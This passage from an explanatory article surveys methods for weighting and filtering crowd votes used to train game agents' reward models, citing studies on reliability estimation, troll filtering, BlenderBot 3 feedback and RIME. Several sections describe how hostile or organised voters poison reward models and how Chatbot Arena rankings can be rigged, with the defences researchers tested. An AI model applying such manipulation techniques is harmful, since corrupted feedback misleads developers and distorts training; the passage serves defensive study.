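To keep the arithmetic short, each player here has a single reliability for both answers, and jumps and failures are equally likely.

In the first round, the developer treats the majority's labels as correct. Dina and Emil each match five of the six, so their estimated reliability is 83%, and a vote from either multiplies the odds by 5. Fay and Gus each match four, or 67%, which gives a factor of 2. Hal matches three, or 50%, so his votes don't change the odds.

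On clip 6, Dina and Emil say "yes", which gives a factor of 5 × 5 = 25 for a jump. Fay and Gus say "no", which gives a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 against it. The odds of a jump are therefore 25 to 4, a probability of 86%. The label changes to "yes", although three of the five players said "no". The other five labels stay the same, each with a probability of at least 96%.

In the second round, the developer scores the players against the new labels, weighting each label by its probability. Dina and Emil each get 86% of a point for clip 6, up from zero. Their reliability rises to 95%, while Fay's and Gus's falls to 52% and Hal's to 36%. With these figures, the probability of a jump in clip 6 rises to 99.8%. Hal's "no" is now weak evidence for "yes", because his reliability is below 50%.

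That is a lot of confidence for 30 votes, and it depends on Dina and Emil having voted independently. If they are friends who decide each vote together over voice chat, the table looks the same, but the vote on clip 6 is effectively three against one. The procedure would still treat the pair as experts, because it estimates reliability only from how often people agree.

The full procedure gives each judge a separate error rate for each true answer, which accounts for people who always say "no". Toloka's *DawidSkene* describes a software library that stores each judge's error rates in a matrix and alternates between the same two steps.

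Each round of Dawid and Skene's algorithm improves how well the estimates fit the votes. They call it a "slow but sure way" to find the best fit, but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that the rounds often end at estimates that are only better than similar ones, not necessarily the best overall. The result depends on the first guess, and the majority's labels can be a poor first guess.

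### Reading reliability from pairs of judges

Parisi and colleagues found a way to estimate judges' reliability without guessing any labels first. Their method relies on good judges agreeing with one another more often than bad ones do.

Suppose that three judges vote on many clips, half of which show real jumps. The first and second agree on 66% of the clips, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. If their errors are independent, each of these numbers is a product of two factors, one for each judge, where a judge's factor is $2p-1$. The first judge's factor is therefore

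$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8$$

which means a reliability of 90%. The other two turn out to be right 70% and 60% of the time. The developer has graded all three without knowing whether the pet jumped in a single clip.

With more judges, the method uses the covariance of every pair, which measures how far their votes rise and fall together. For judges $i$ and $j$, it equals

$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

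where $\pi_i$ is the average of judge $i$'s success rates on real jumps and on failures, and $b$ is the share of real jumps minus the share of failures. A table of numbers built from products like these has one dominant pattern, its leading eigenvector $v$. The entries of $v$ are proportional to the judges' factors $2\pi_i - 1$. The label for clip $k$ is then

$$\hat y_k = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i f_i(x_k)\, v_i\Big)$$

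where $f_i(x_k)$ is +1 or −1, according to judge $i$'s vote. Parisi and colleagues call this the Spectral Meta-Learner.

These weights only approximate the log-odds, and the approximation is best for judges who are close to guessing. A 90% judge has a factor of 0.8 and a 60% judge has 0.2, so five 60% judges would now outvote the 90% judge, whereas with the exact weights they would lose. This error matters little, because the exact weights gave the 90% judge's answer only a 54% chance of being correct. Parisi and colleagues also started Dawid and Skene's procedure from the spectral labels, which consistently gave better results than starting from the majority vote.

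The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Judges who are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as judges who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, so the developer can't tell from agreement alone which group they have. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most judges are better than chance.

The method also needs pairs of people who have judged many of the same clips. With 100 shared clips, each covariance has a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than the covariance of 0.08 between the second and third judges in the example. Most judged evaluations in the first run of the robot stream had a single vote, so most pairs of viewers would have had few or no clips in common.

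### Weighted votes in simulated crowds

Chhan and colleagues applied the spectral method to pairwise comparisons by simulated voters, each of whom judged every pair of clips. They generated 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 voters, and compared weighted labels with majority labels on clips of a simulated walking robot.

Weighting gave more accurate labels in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was mostly between zero and four percentage points, and was larger when the voters' error rates differed widely. The log-odds formula predicts this, because equally reliable voters get equal weights, which makes the result a majority vote. In nearly all cases, the weighted labels were also more accurate than those of the best single voter.

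A few points of label accuracy can still matter to the agent. Chhan and colleagues chose a crowd of 15 for which weighting was about four points more accurate than majority vote, and used the crowd's labels to train agents on three movement tasks. The agents trained on weighted labels did better on all three tasks, and on two of them came close to agents trained on error-free labels. The agents differed much less with another crowd, chosen because the two methods were about equally accurate. The researchers suggest that small gains build up because more accurate labels bring the reward model closer to the true reward early in training, which helps the agent learn.

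The experiment used the first crowd because weighting was expected to help there. It therefore shows how much four points can matter, but gives little evidence of how often they would be available with a real crowd.

### Asking several trainers about uncertain actions

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several trainers. The program estimates each trainer's reliability and updates the estimate as votes come in. A trainer's votes count for more if they agree with the actions that currently look best, and this weighting in turn affects which actions look best. As in Advise, the agent also learns from the game's own score, which helps determine which actions look best.

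The trainers were again simulated. The game experiments used four, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Their exact log-odds weights would be 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85.

A test on a 5-by-5 version of Pac-Man shows why the program should estimate reliability. Agents received feedback that was right 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the time. Agents that used a fixed figure of 80% did poorly when the true figure was lower. Agents that estimated the figure did well in every case, although an agent given the correct figure of 80% did slightly better.

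The program initially assumes that trainers are reliable, treating each one as if they had already given 100 answers, 90 of them right. This keeps a few unlucky votes from sharply lowering a good trainer's weight, but it also slows the fall in a bad trainer's weight. If the program could check each answer immediately, a trainer who is right 30% of the time would need 200 votes before their weight fell to zero. A developer with casual viewers should start with a more modest assumption.

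Erskine and colleagues also saved votes by asking only about actions whose quality was in doubt. After each game, the program ranked the agent's actions by uncertainty. If the agent can choose among five actions, one with a 20% probability of being the best ranks first, because 20% is no better than a random guess. An action with a 93% probability ranks far down the list.

The researchers measured performance over the whole of training, so faster learning gives a higher score:

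| Game | No feedback | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, maze | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |

Choosing the questions helped most in the maze, where the agent has to get through narrow gaps and one wrong step can end the attempt. On the open map and in Taxi, several routes are equally good, so the program can be unsure which action is best when the choice hardly matters. The experiments did not include a version that counted the four trainers equally, so these results are better evidence about choosing questions than about weighting.

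### Using a hostile judge in reverse

Both the spectral method and Dawid and Skene's procedure work best when judges have voted on the same clips. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this requirement by learning the weights and the reward model together. They add a trust value $\alpha_k$ for judge $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

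If the reward model gives the first clip a total score 1 higher than the second, a judge with a trust value of 1 prefers the first clip 73% of the time. A judge with a value of 0 picks at random, and one with a value of −1 prefers the first clip only 27% of the time. Training raises a judge's trust value if they tend to pick the clip with the higher score and lowers it if they tend to pick the other. The judges don't need to have seen the same clips, because they all share one reward model.

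The method has the same ambiguity as the spectral one. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the forecasts unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed scores would learn to do what the reliable judges disliked. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores every clip at zero, so the first training step follows the majority.

The judges in every experiment were simulated too. The scores came out the right way round in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one who systematically gave reversed answers, but in none of the runs with one reliable judge and three who gave reversed answers. When the scores started at large random values, the method succeeded in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority, so the result depends on the starting scores as well as the judges.

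They then tried every mixture of reliable, random and hostile judges in groups of ten. The method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable judges outnumbered hostile ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal.

They also trained agents on simulated robot tasks with three reliable judges and one hostile one. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that trusted everyone equally stayed near zero. On a walking task, a hostile judge was more useful than one who answered at random, because the program can work out the right answer from someone who always gives the wrong one. With 500 comparisons from two reliable judges, two random ones and one hostile one, the agent scored 533. When another random judge replaced the hostile one, it scored 263.

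Learning from a hostile judge only works if the judge is consistent. When the simulated opponent reversed its answers only some of the time, the trust value moved towards zero and the program gave those answers little weight. A hostile viewer who sometimes votes honestly would therefore be hard to learn from.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested a version of Dawid and Skene's model with the same reward network. It learned more slowly on the walking task and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for their own method.

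Giving a judge a negative weight, which reverses their votes, is risky when the question is a matter of taste. A player who prefers a calm pet to a lively one may disagree with the majority on nearly every pair, just as a hostile judge would. If that player's weight is negative, each of their votes for a calm pet makes the pet livelier.

### Nine players and one dinosaur

In *Crowdsourcing Controller*, Lesniak and Maistro (2022) tested reliability weights with real people in a live game, although the people steered the character and no agent learned from them. Nine university students jointly controlled the dinosaur in a copy of Chrome's built-in game, where it has to jump over or duck under obstacles. Each student pressed keys as if playing alone, and the program combined the presses into one command.

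Every player began with a reliability score of 1. After each command, players who had chosen an unpopular key lost points and the others gained them. For example, if eight players jump and one ducks, the one who ducked loses 0.4 and the others gain 0.05 each. After three such losses, that player has a score of −0.2, and their presses count against whatever they choose. Scores could not fall below −0.5, to limit how much someone who dropped out for a while and returned would distort the vote. The researchers hid the scores from players to avoid discouraging those with little influence.

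The group's average game score was 255 with reliability weights and 194 with a plain majority vote. Lesniak and Maistro doubt that better decisions caused the higher score, because the students had similar skills and mostly agreed on which key to press. The researchers also compared each system's commands with those that Dawid and Skene's procedure produced after the games, and the plain majority vote's commands matched every time.

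They suggest that the gain came from speed. The program gave a command once the weighted votes reached a threshold, so a few players with high scores could trigger one sooner, which helps when an obstacle is close. With nine players and a handful of attempts, some of the gain may also have been due to chance.

Before the live sessions, the researchers tested the system with 14 artificial players, ranging from perfect to random. The weights made a much larger difference in these tests, with an average game score of 852 compared with 474 for majority vote. The perfect player ended up with about as much influence as seven ordinary players. In Chhan and colleagues' simulated crowds, weights also mattered most when skills varied widely.

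Several students said afterwards that they were frustrated when the dinosaur crashed even though they had pressed the right key. Weighting may make this worse, because players who press the right key can lose the vote even when they are in the majority.

### When agreement is mistaken for skill

Without gold questions, all of these methods rely on the majority being right more often than wrong, which is sometimes barely true. In the Atari game Enduro, the majority of six paid raters picked the better recording only 59% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore have agreed with the majority 59% of the time, and one who guessed would have agreed half the time. A developer would need well over 100 votes from each judge to tell them apart with any confidence.

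The methods also assume that judges make independent errors. Suppose that each novice in a large crowd judges 90% of ordinary moves in a strategy game correctly, but only 30% of clever sacrifices. The majority will then be wrong about nearly every sacrifice. If half the clips show a sacrifice, the majority will be right about roughly half the clips, while a skilled player who judges 90% of both kinds of move correctly will be right about 90% of them.

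A novice matches this majority on 80% of the clips, and the skilled player matches it on only 50%. Dawid and Skene's procedure would therefore give each novice a weight of 1.39 and the skilled player a weight of zero. The correct weights are 0.41 for each novice and 2.20 for the skilled player. More rounds don't help, because the novices' votes reproduce the labels used to calculate the weights. The spectral method would also wrongly rank the novices above the skilled player, with estimated accuracies of about 82% and 63%.

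The crowd's answers contain no sign of the mistake, so the developer needs other evidence. Gold questions would reveal it only if they included sacrifices, because the novices and the skilled player would both score 90% on a test of ordinary moves.

The danger grows if players know that agreement earns them influence. Lesniak and Maistro's system and Overwatch's investigator scores both rewarded people for matching the majority. A player who spots the sacrifice but expects the others to miss it has a reason to vote with them, and doing so would deprive the developer of the one correct answer.

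### Viewers who vote six times

Simulated judges don't leave, so each can give far more judgements than a typical member of a real crowd. In Hosseini and colleagues' walking task, five simulated judges shared at least 500 comparisons, or about 100 each. By contrast, half of the voters in the third run of the robot stream voted six times or fewer, and 218 of the 254 people who gave Cobot feedback did so 20 times or fewer.

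Weights based on so few votes can do harm. Suppose a viewer is right 60% of the time in the long run and has judged six clips, and the developer knows the right answers to all six. There is an 18% chance that the viewer gets two or fewer right, in which case the developer would reverse the votes of a judge who is better than chance. There is a 23% chance that the viewer gets five or six right, which would make the viewer's weight at least four times too large.

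A common remedy is to start from the crowd's average and adjust the estimate gradually as each person answers more questions. If players are right 65% of the time on average, the developer can treat every newcomer as having already given 20 answers, 13 of them right. A viewer who then gets six out of six has an estimated reliability of 73%, and one who gets two out of six has 58%. A few wrong answers therefore don't cause anyone's votes to be counted in reverse. The weights also stay close to equal, so for most viewers the result will hardly differ from a plain majority vote.

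The developer can also measure reliability by group instead of by individual player. If 200 players from the same skill bracket each answer six gold questions, the developer can use the 1,200 answers to estimate the group's average reliability to within about three percentage points. The developer can then apply the bracket's weight to new players from their first vote. If skill at the game doesn't go with skill at judging it, every bracket will have about the same score on the gold questions.

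Individual weights make sense for the few people who vote constantly. One viewer in the robot stream's third run voted 3,963 times. By the square-root rule, that viewer could have answered 63 gold questions. For a judge who is right 60% of the time, that is enough to measure accuracy to within about 12 percentage points.

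## How can careless, hostile or organised voters be filtered out?

Most viewers vote too rarely for a developer to estimate a reliability weight for each one. A developer who suspects that some votes are worthless can instead discard individual votes, discard all votes from particular voters, or limit each voter's influence.

These options discard different amounts of data. Suppose that 100 players cast ten votes each, and five of them deliberately press the wrong button eight times out of ten, producing 40 bad votes in 1,000. A filter that removes 80% of bad votes and 10% of good ones would discard 32 bad votes and 96 good ones. Dropping the five players would remove all 40 bad votes and only ten good ones, if the developer can identify those players. Counting only five votes per player would discard half the data and leave the share of bad votes at about 4%, because the hostile players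 vote no more often than anyone else. A limit is useful against a player who votes 500 times.

### Judging a vote by the voter's record

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether it is better to look for bad feedback in single messages or in a user's whole record. In their main test, a program learned from users' labels to tell safe messages from toxic ones. The researchers took 200 messages from paid workers and divided them among simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who reversed 80% of their labels.

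To check a single message, the researchers split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. If the prediction disagreed with the user's label, they removed the message or reversed its label. To check a user, they counted the disagreements across all of that user's messages and removed the user if there were too many. They then trained the program on what was left and measured its errors on 1,000 new messages:

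| Filter | Error with no trolls | Error with half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages from the rest | 5% | 12% |
| Score each message together with the user's record | 4% | 15% |
| Remove all trolling, using the known answers | 4% | 8% |

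Tracking each user's record helps because the checking model makes mistakes too. Suppose it is wrong a quarter of the time. If it judges each message separately, it catches 75% of the reversed labels but also flags 25% of the correct ones. If the developer instead flags a user only after disagreements on at least six of ten messages, and the model's mistakes are independent, this still catches about 75% of the trolls but flags only 2% of the helpers.

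Even so, removing whole users did worse than removing single messages. The trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and with only 200 messages the program needed those labels. The combined filter did best because it could keep the correct labels of users who had not misbehaved enough to be removed. But only 54% of the messages it removed were troll messages, so nearly half had correct labels.

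The scoring method in the table is a gentler way to use the record. It gives message $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label, $\bar f$ is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the model is undecided about whether a pet jumped, so $f(x)$ is 0.5 for a player's "yes", and $\alpha$ is also 0.5. If the player's other votes average 0.9, this one scores 0.70. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.35. A cut-off at 0.5 keeps the first player's vote and removes the second's.

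Every filter failed against one kind of troll, who submitted only toxic messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all as safe. The error was 21% without a filter, 28% with the combined filter and 38% when the researchers removed suspicious users. Ju and colleagues think this was partly because nobody else had labelled such messages correctly, so the checking model had no correct labels to compare with the trolls'. The same could happen in a game if only a hostile group voted on a rare command.

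### What BlenderBot 3's users did

In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations.

That figure describes conversations, not votes. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length. People voted less often in these conversations. The paper's figures imply that about a fifth of all thumbs up and down came from adversarial conversations.

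Many of those votes were probably sincere. Three paid raters judged each reply in a sample. The raters considered 92% of liked replies good in ordinary conversations and 81% in adversarial ones. For replies that users had marked as off topic, the figures were 39% and 36%. Somebody who insults a chatbot can still give an honest opinion of its answers, so a developer who discarded all votes from rude players would lose a lot of useful feedback.

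The raters also judged about half of all disliked replies to be good. Some of those dislikes may have been careless or malicious, but the person in the conversation may also have understood the question better than the raters did.

Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 94,000 of the users' votes. It predicted the paid raters' judgements correctly 80.7% of the time. Removing all feedback from users who disagreed too often with a checking model raised this to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than in the simulated test, where half of the users were trolls. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid raters reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised this to 89.2%. The filter therefore closed only a small part of the gap between training on users' votes and training on paid raters' labels, although the comparison favours models trained on paid raters' labels because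 paid raters also labelled the test examples.

### Filtering out votes that the reward model finds surprising

A developer who doesn't know who cast each vote can still look for votes that don't fit the rest. Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. The votes that a reward model predicts well early in training are therefore more likely to be correct, and the developer can train on those first.

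Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter for pairwise comparisons on this idea. For each comparison, it calculates $D = -\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's answer. An answer that the model considered 90% likely has a $D$ of 0.11, and one it considered 1% likely has a $D$ of 4.6. RIME trains on the comparison if $D$ is below

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + 0.5\rho + \beta_t s$$

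Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the comparisons that RIME accepted at the last update, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $D$. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, RIME at first sets aside answers to which the model gave a probability below 4%. Once $\beta_t$ reaches 1, that threshold is 11%. If the probability is below 0.1%, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version.

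This filtering depends on the reward model being roughly right, which it isn't at the start. RIME therefore first trains the model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it begins with some knowledge of the task instead of random weights.

The researchers tested RIME on six simulated robot tasks with a program as the judge. These are the average results on four of them when the program gave the wrong answer 30% of the time:

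| Task | Comparisons | Without filter | With RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (score) | 1,000 | 431 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking (score) | 4,000 | 125 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 20,000 | 22% | 80% |
| Using a hammer (success) | 80,000 | 9% | 59% |

Results on the hammer task varied widely from run to run. On the button task, RIME's success rate was 51% without reversing labels, so reversing them helped a lot. This makes sense when errors are random, because a confident model is then usually right about which labels are wrong.

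A filter still needs enough votes to work well. With 500 votes on the two-legged task, RIME scored 909 when 10% of them were wrong and 493 when 30% were wrong. Doubling the number of votes to 1,000, with 30% still wrong, raised the score to 741.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with real people. Five students from unrelated subjects gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a scoring rule written by experts. The agent trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row, and did much better than one trained without it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test, and some of the disagreements may have been reasonable opinions about what a good backflip looks like.

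More recent work focuses on errors that aren't random. In 2026 the trust values of Hosseini and colleagues did better in simulation than RIME when one judge in four was hostile. They point out that RIME wasn't designed for this, since it treats each comparison separately and doesn't detect that the wrong answers come from one person. Among the other methods they list, TREND also reduces the influence of comparisons that look wrong, while RE-PO, for language models, estimates each annotator's reliability and each label's correctness together.

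### When the surprising vote is correct

A vote can disagree with a reward model's prediction when either the vote or the model is wrong. If a skilled player approves of a sacrifice that the model scores as a blunder, the filter may drop the vote as an error, even though training on it could have improved the model.

Removing votes that the reward model rates as unlikely can also exaggerate how much the crowd agrees. Suppose 75% of players prefer a jumping pet to a hopping one, and the reward model learns this. If the developer then removes every vote to which the model gives a probability below 30%, all the votes for hopping disappear and the preference looks unanimous.

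RIME's design partly answers the objection. The filter is most tolerant early on, when the model has learned least, and it loosens again if unfamiliar behaviour makes the values of $D$ vary more. It also repeats the test at each update, so a vote excluded at one update can count later. But the model's predictions have to change first, which is difficult if the filter keeps removing the votes that would change them. Clever sacrifices also tend to appear late, once the agent plays well, and by then the filter is strict.

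A player who is usually right about ordinary moves will have a high average, which may be enough to keep an unexpected vote about a sacrifice from being filtered out. Someone who votes mainly on unusual moves won't have this protection, because their record will look like a troll's.

Filters did little harm in tests where every label was correct. In the test by Ju and colleagues, filtering raised the error from 4% to at most 6%. RIME did about as well as unfiltered methods, but the correct answers in its tests followed a fixed scoring rule, and the tests included nothing like a sacrifice that only experts understand.

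A better response is for the developer to show the clip behind a surprising vote to more players or to an expert before training on it. This takes little extra work if such votes are rare, and if an expert confirms the vote, the developer has found a mistake in the reward model.

### Organised voting on Chatbot Arena

People who coordinate their votes are harder to detect than lone trolls. The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one.

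*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many dishonest votes would change the ranking by adding simulated votes to an offline copy of the site's records. In the simulation, 557 votes were enough to push the top chatbot, which had 14,514 votes, down to second place. Moving a leading chatbot by one place often took fewer than 1,000 votes, although one with more than 77,000 votes needed 3,125 to fall from third to fourth. Chatbots near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move.

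Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that manipulation could be even more efficient. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate all its scores together, so a vote between two chatbots can also affect the rank of a third. Under ideal conditions, attackers who used this effect raised a chatbot about ten places with 20,000 dishonest votes, compared with about four places if they voted only when that chatbot appeared. When the first study came out, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

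The site already had protection against automated programs, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, it began to add logins and more tests to tell people from programs. The aim is to make cheating expensive. If an attacker needs $N$ votes and each account can cast only $m$ of them, the attack costs about

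$$\frac{N}{m}\,c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{vote}}$$

plus any preparation. For example, 1,000 votes at ten per account require 100 accounts. If the accounts belong to players who each bought a $30 game, they cost $3,000. Free accounts on a streaming site cost mainly the time to create them.

The site can also check whether a user's votes are improbable for an honest visitor. The researchers proposed a test that wrongly flags one honest user in 100, or about 100 people in a crowd of 10,000. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but missed those who copied the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly altered ranking could expose the copying, but everybody else would see a less accurate ranking.

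Min and colleagues tested other defences. Suspending anyone who gave the same answer 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest form of cheating, but attackers could avoid this by varying their answers. Another filter for surprising votes, which discarded votes against a strong favourite, still let a chatbot rise six or seven places. Neither study found a defence that stopped manipulation completely.

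### Why a training loop is different

A thousand votes is a large number in most games. In the 2017 run of the robot stream, each command received about 24 yes/no votes on average. If 16 were "yes" and eight were "no", nine more "no" votes would reverse the majority. Attackers would also find it easier to target a particular agent, because players can see which one they are judging, whereas Chatbot Arena hides the names.

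Bad votes can also do more damage in a training loop than on a ranking site, where the chatbots stay the same however people vote and the site can delete bad votes and recalculate. In a training loop, as Hosseini and colleagues note, an error in the reward model changes the agent's policy, which changes the clips that people judge next. If hostile votes teach a pet to lie still, players will have no jumps left to approve of, and deleting the votes afterwards won't bring the jumps back. The developer has to return to an earlier version of the agent and retrain it, which means keeping earlier versions and recording which votes went into each.

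A game developer has one advantage over a ranking site because nobody needs to see the effect of a vote straight away, so the developer has time to check the votes first.

### Limits on any one person's influence

Requiring a minimum account age or number of hours played makes it harder to vote with accounts created just beforehand. It doesn't stop someone who prepares accounts in advance, and it excludes newcomers, whose opinions a developer needs when training an opponent for beginners. The developer can collect newcomers' votes but use them only once their accounts meet the minimum.

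Rate limits restrict how many votes an account can cast in an hour or a day. The first Chatbot Arena study suggests basing the limit on how many votes ordinary users typically cast, for instance on the median. A limit at the median would restrict the more active half of honest users, so a game that is short of votes should set it higher.

A cap on the number of events per voter limits each person's share of the training data, however long they take to vote. With a cap of 20, User M, Cobot's most active trainer, would have supplied less than 3% of the feedback instead of nearly a fifth, but the developer would have lost 97% of M's feedback. Cobot didn't face this trade-off because it learned a separate policy for each user. For an agent that everyone shares, the developer can keep all of M's events and reduce the weight of each. Neither capping nor reweighting works if one person controls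 many accounts, so both need some check on who owns the accounts.

The game can also guard against organised groups by asking a random selection of players to judge each clip, so that a group can't flood a vote just by turning up together. This also deals with campaigns by sincere fans of lively pets, who break no rules but might otherwise outnumber the other voters that day.

If the developer waits before training on votes, there is time to notice a sudden wave of them and compare the accounts involved. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes such a plan, in which Meta would collect conversations, filter them by user and then release retrained versions of the chatbot. But the agent improves more slowly, and by the time the votes are used they may refer to behaviour it no longer shows.

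Finally, experts can check a random sample of the votes. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. They should also check a sample of the votes the filter rejected, because the developer can't otherwise tell how many good votes it discards. For questions of taste, they can check only that the clip showed what the question asked about and that the voter was there to see it.

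## What goes wrong even when the votes are counted well?

If a developer removes the careless votes, weights the rest correctly and collects so many that chance no longer matters, the reward model will predict quite accurately which behaviour players approve of. An agent trained on it can still turn out badly. Players may want different things, so that a single prediction describes none of them very well. The agent may also learn to win approval in ways that have little to do with playing well.

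### Sixty mild votes against forty strong ones

Suppose a studio has to choose between two companions for its game. Sixty percent of its players prefer A by 1 unit of enjoyment, and 40% prefer B by 5 units. A wins the vote 60 to 40. But if each group's less favoured companion counts as zero, A gives players an average of 0.6 units and B gives them 2.0.

Nobody made a mistake here, so there is no noise or bias to remove, and more votes only make the studio more certain of the 60–40 split. A reward model would score A 0.41 higher than B. It would learn the same gap if A were slightly better by every player's standards but players often chose B by mistake.

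B isn't obviously the right choice. To add up enjoyment, the studio has to assume that a unit of enjoyment means the same for every player, and players who know that strong feelings count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Still, a studio that looks only at the vote won't notice that it has a choice.

Random error can help B's supporters. If one unit of enjoyment equals a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula, A's supporters, whose preference is mild, choose A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters choose B more than 99% of the time. A then gets 44% of the votes and loses. If the studio asks each player many times and keeps only their most frequent answer, A wins 60 to 40 again, because this removes the inconsistent answers that were the only sign of how little A's supporters cared.

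### What a reward model does with mixed tastes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a developer pools comparisons from people who want different things. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the alternatives by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each alternative by how often it beats the others:

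$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of alternatives and $p(a,b)$ is the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$.

With only two companions, the Borda count picks the majority's favourite, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose the 60% rank the companions A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% against each of the others, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. B therefore overtakes A, even though no player has changed their mind and nobody ranks C first. A studio could change what its agent learns just by adding a batch of weak clips to the comparisons.

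In this example B also had the higher average enjoyment, but only by chance. The reward model would rank B first even if the 60% adored A and the 40% barely cared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to vote insincerely. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. A filter for careless or hostile votes would probably miss these votes, because the players casting them answer consistently and belong to the majority.

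Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two companions show why. If the 40% preferred B by half a unit instead of 5, and everybody answered consistently, the answers would be the same, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.2.

The ranking matches average satisfaction when people's differences act like independent random errors that affect every alternative equally. A taste for lively pets doesn't act this way, because it raises the scores of all the lively clips together and lowers those of the calm ones.

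Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and vote against answers about a grant for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. A game could lose a companion that reads signs aloud in the same way, because it mildly annoys most players, even though players who can't read the signs need it to play.

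### Giving each clip a range of scores

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each alternative a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each alternative, and predicts that people will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

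where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. Suppose an ordinary clip has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A clip with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation beats it 92% of the time. A clip with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 beats it only 69% of the time, because some people dislike it. The model learns a wide range for a clip that beats strong rivals surprisingly often and also loses to weak ones.

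Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model did not receive this information. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The figure was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% when they combined the two. The drop therefore revealed that the combined data mixed two standards.

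They then scored each reply by the bottom end of its range, so a reply got a high score only if it did well by both standards. They tested this on prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. The other version of their method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on harmless questions fell slightly, from 68% to 66%.

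A studio could use the same approach to avoid companions that some players hate, although the approach would tend to favour bland ones. The two sets of instructions in the test also differ more sharply than most players' tastes do. A wide range doesn't show which players like a clip, so Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers look at such clips themselves before releasing anything.

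### Finding a minority in the votes

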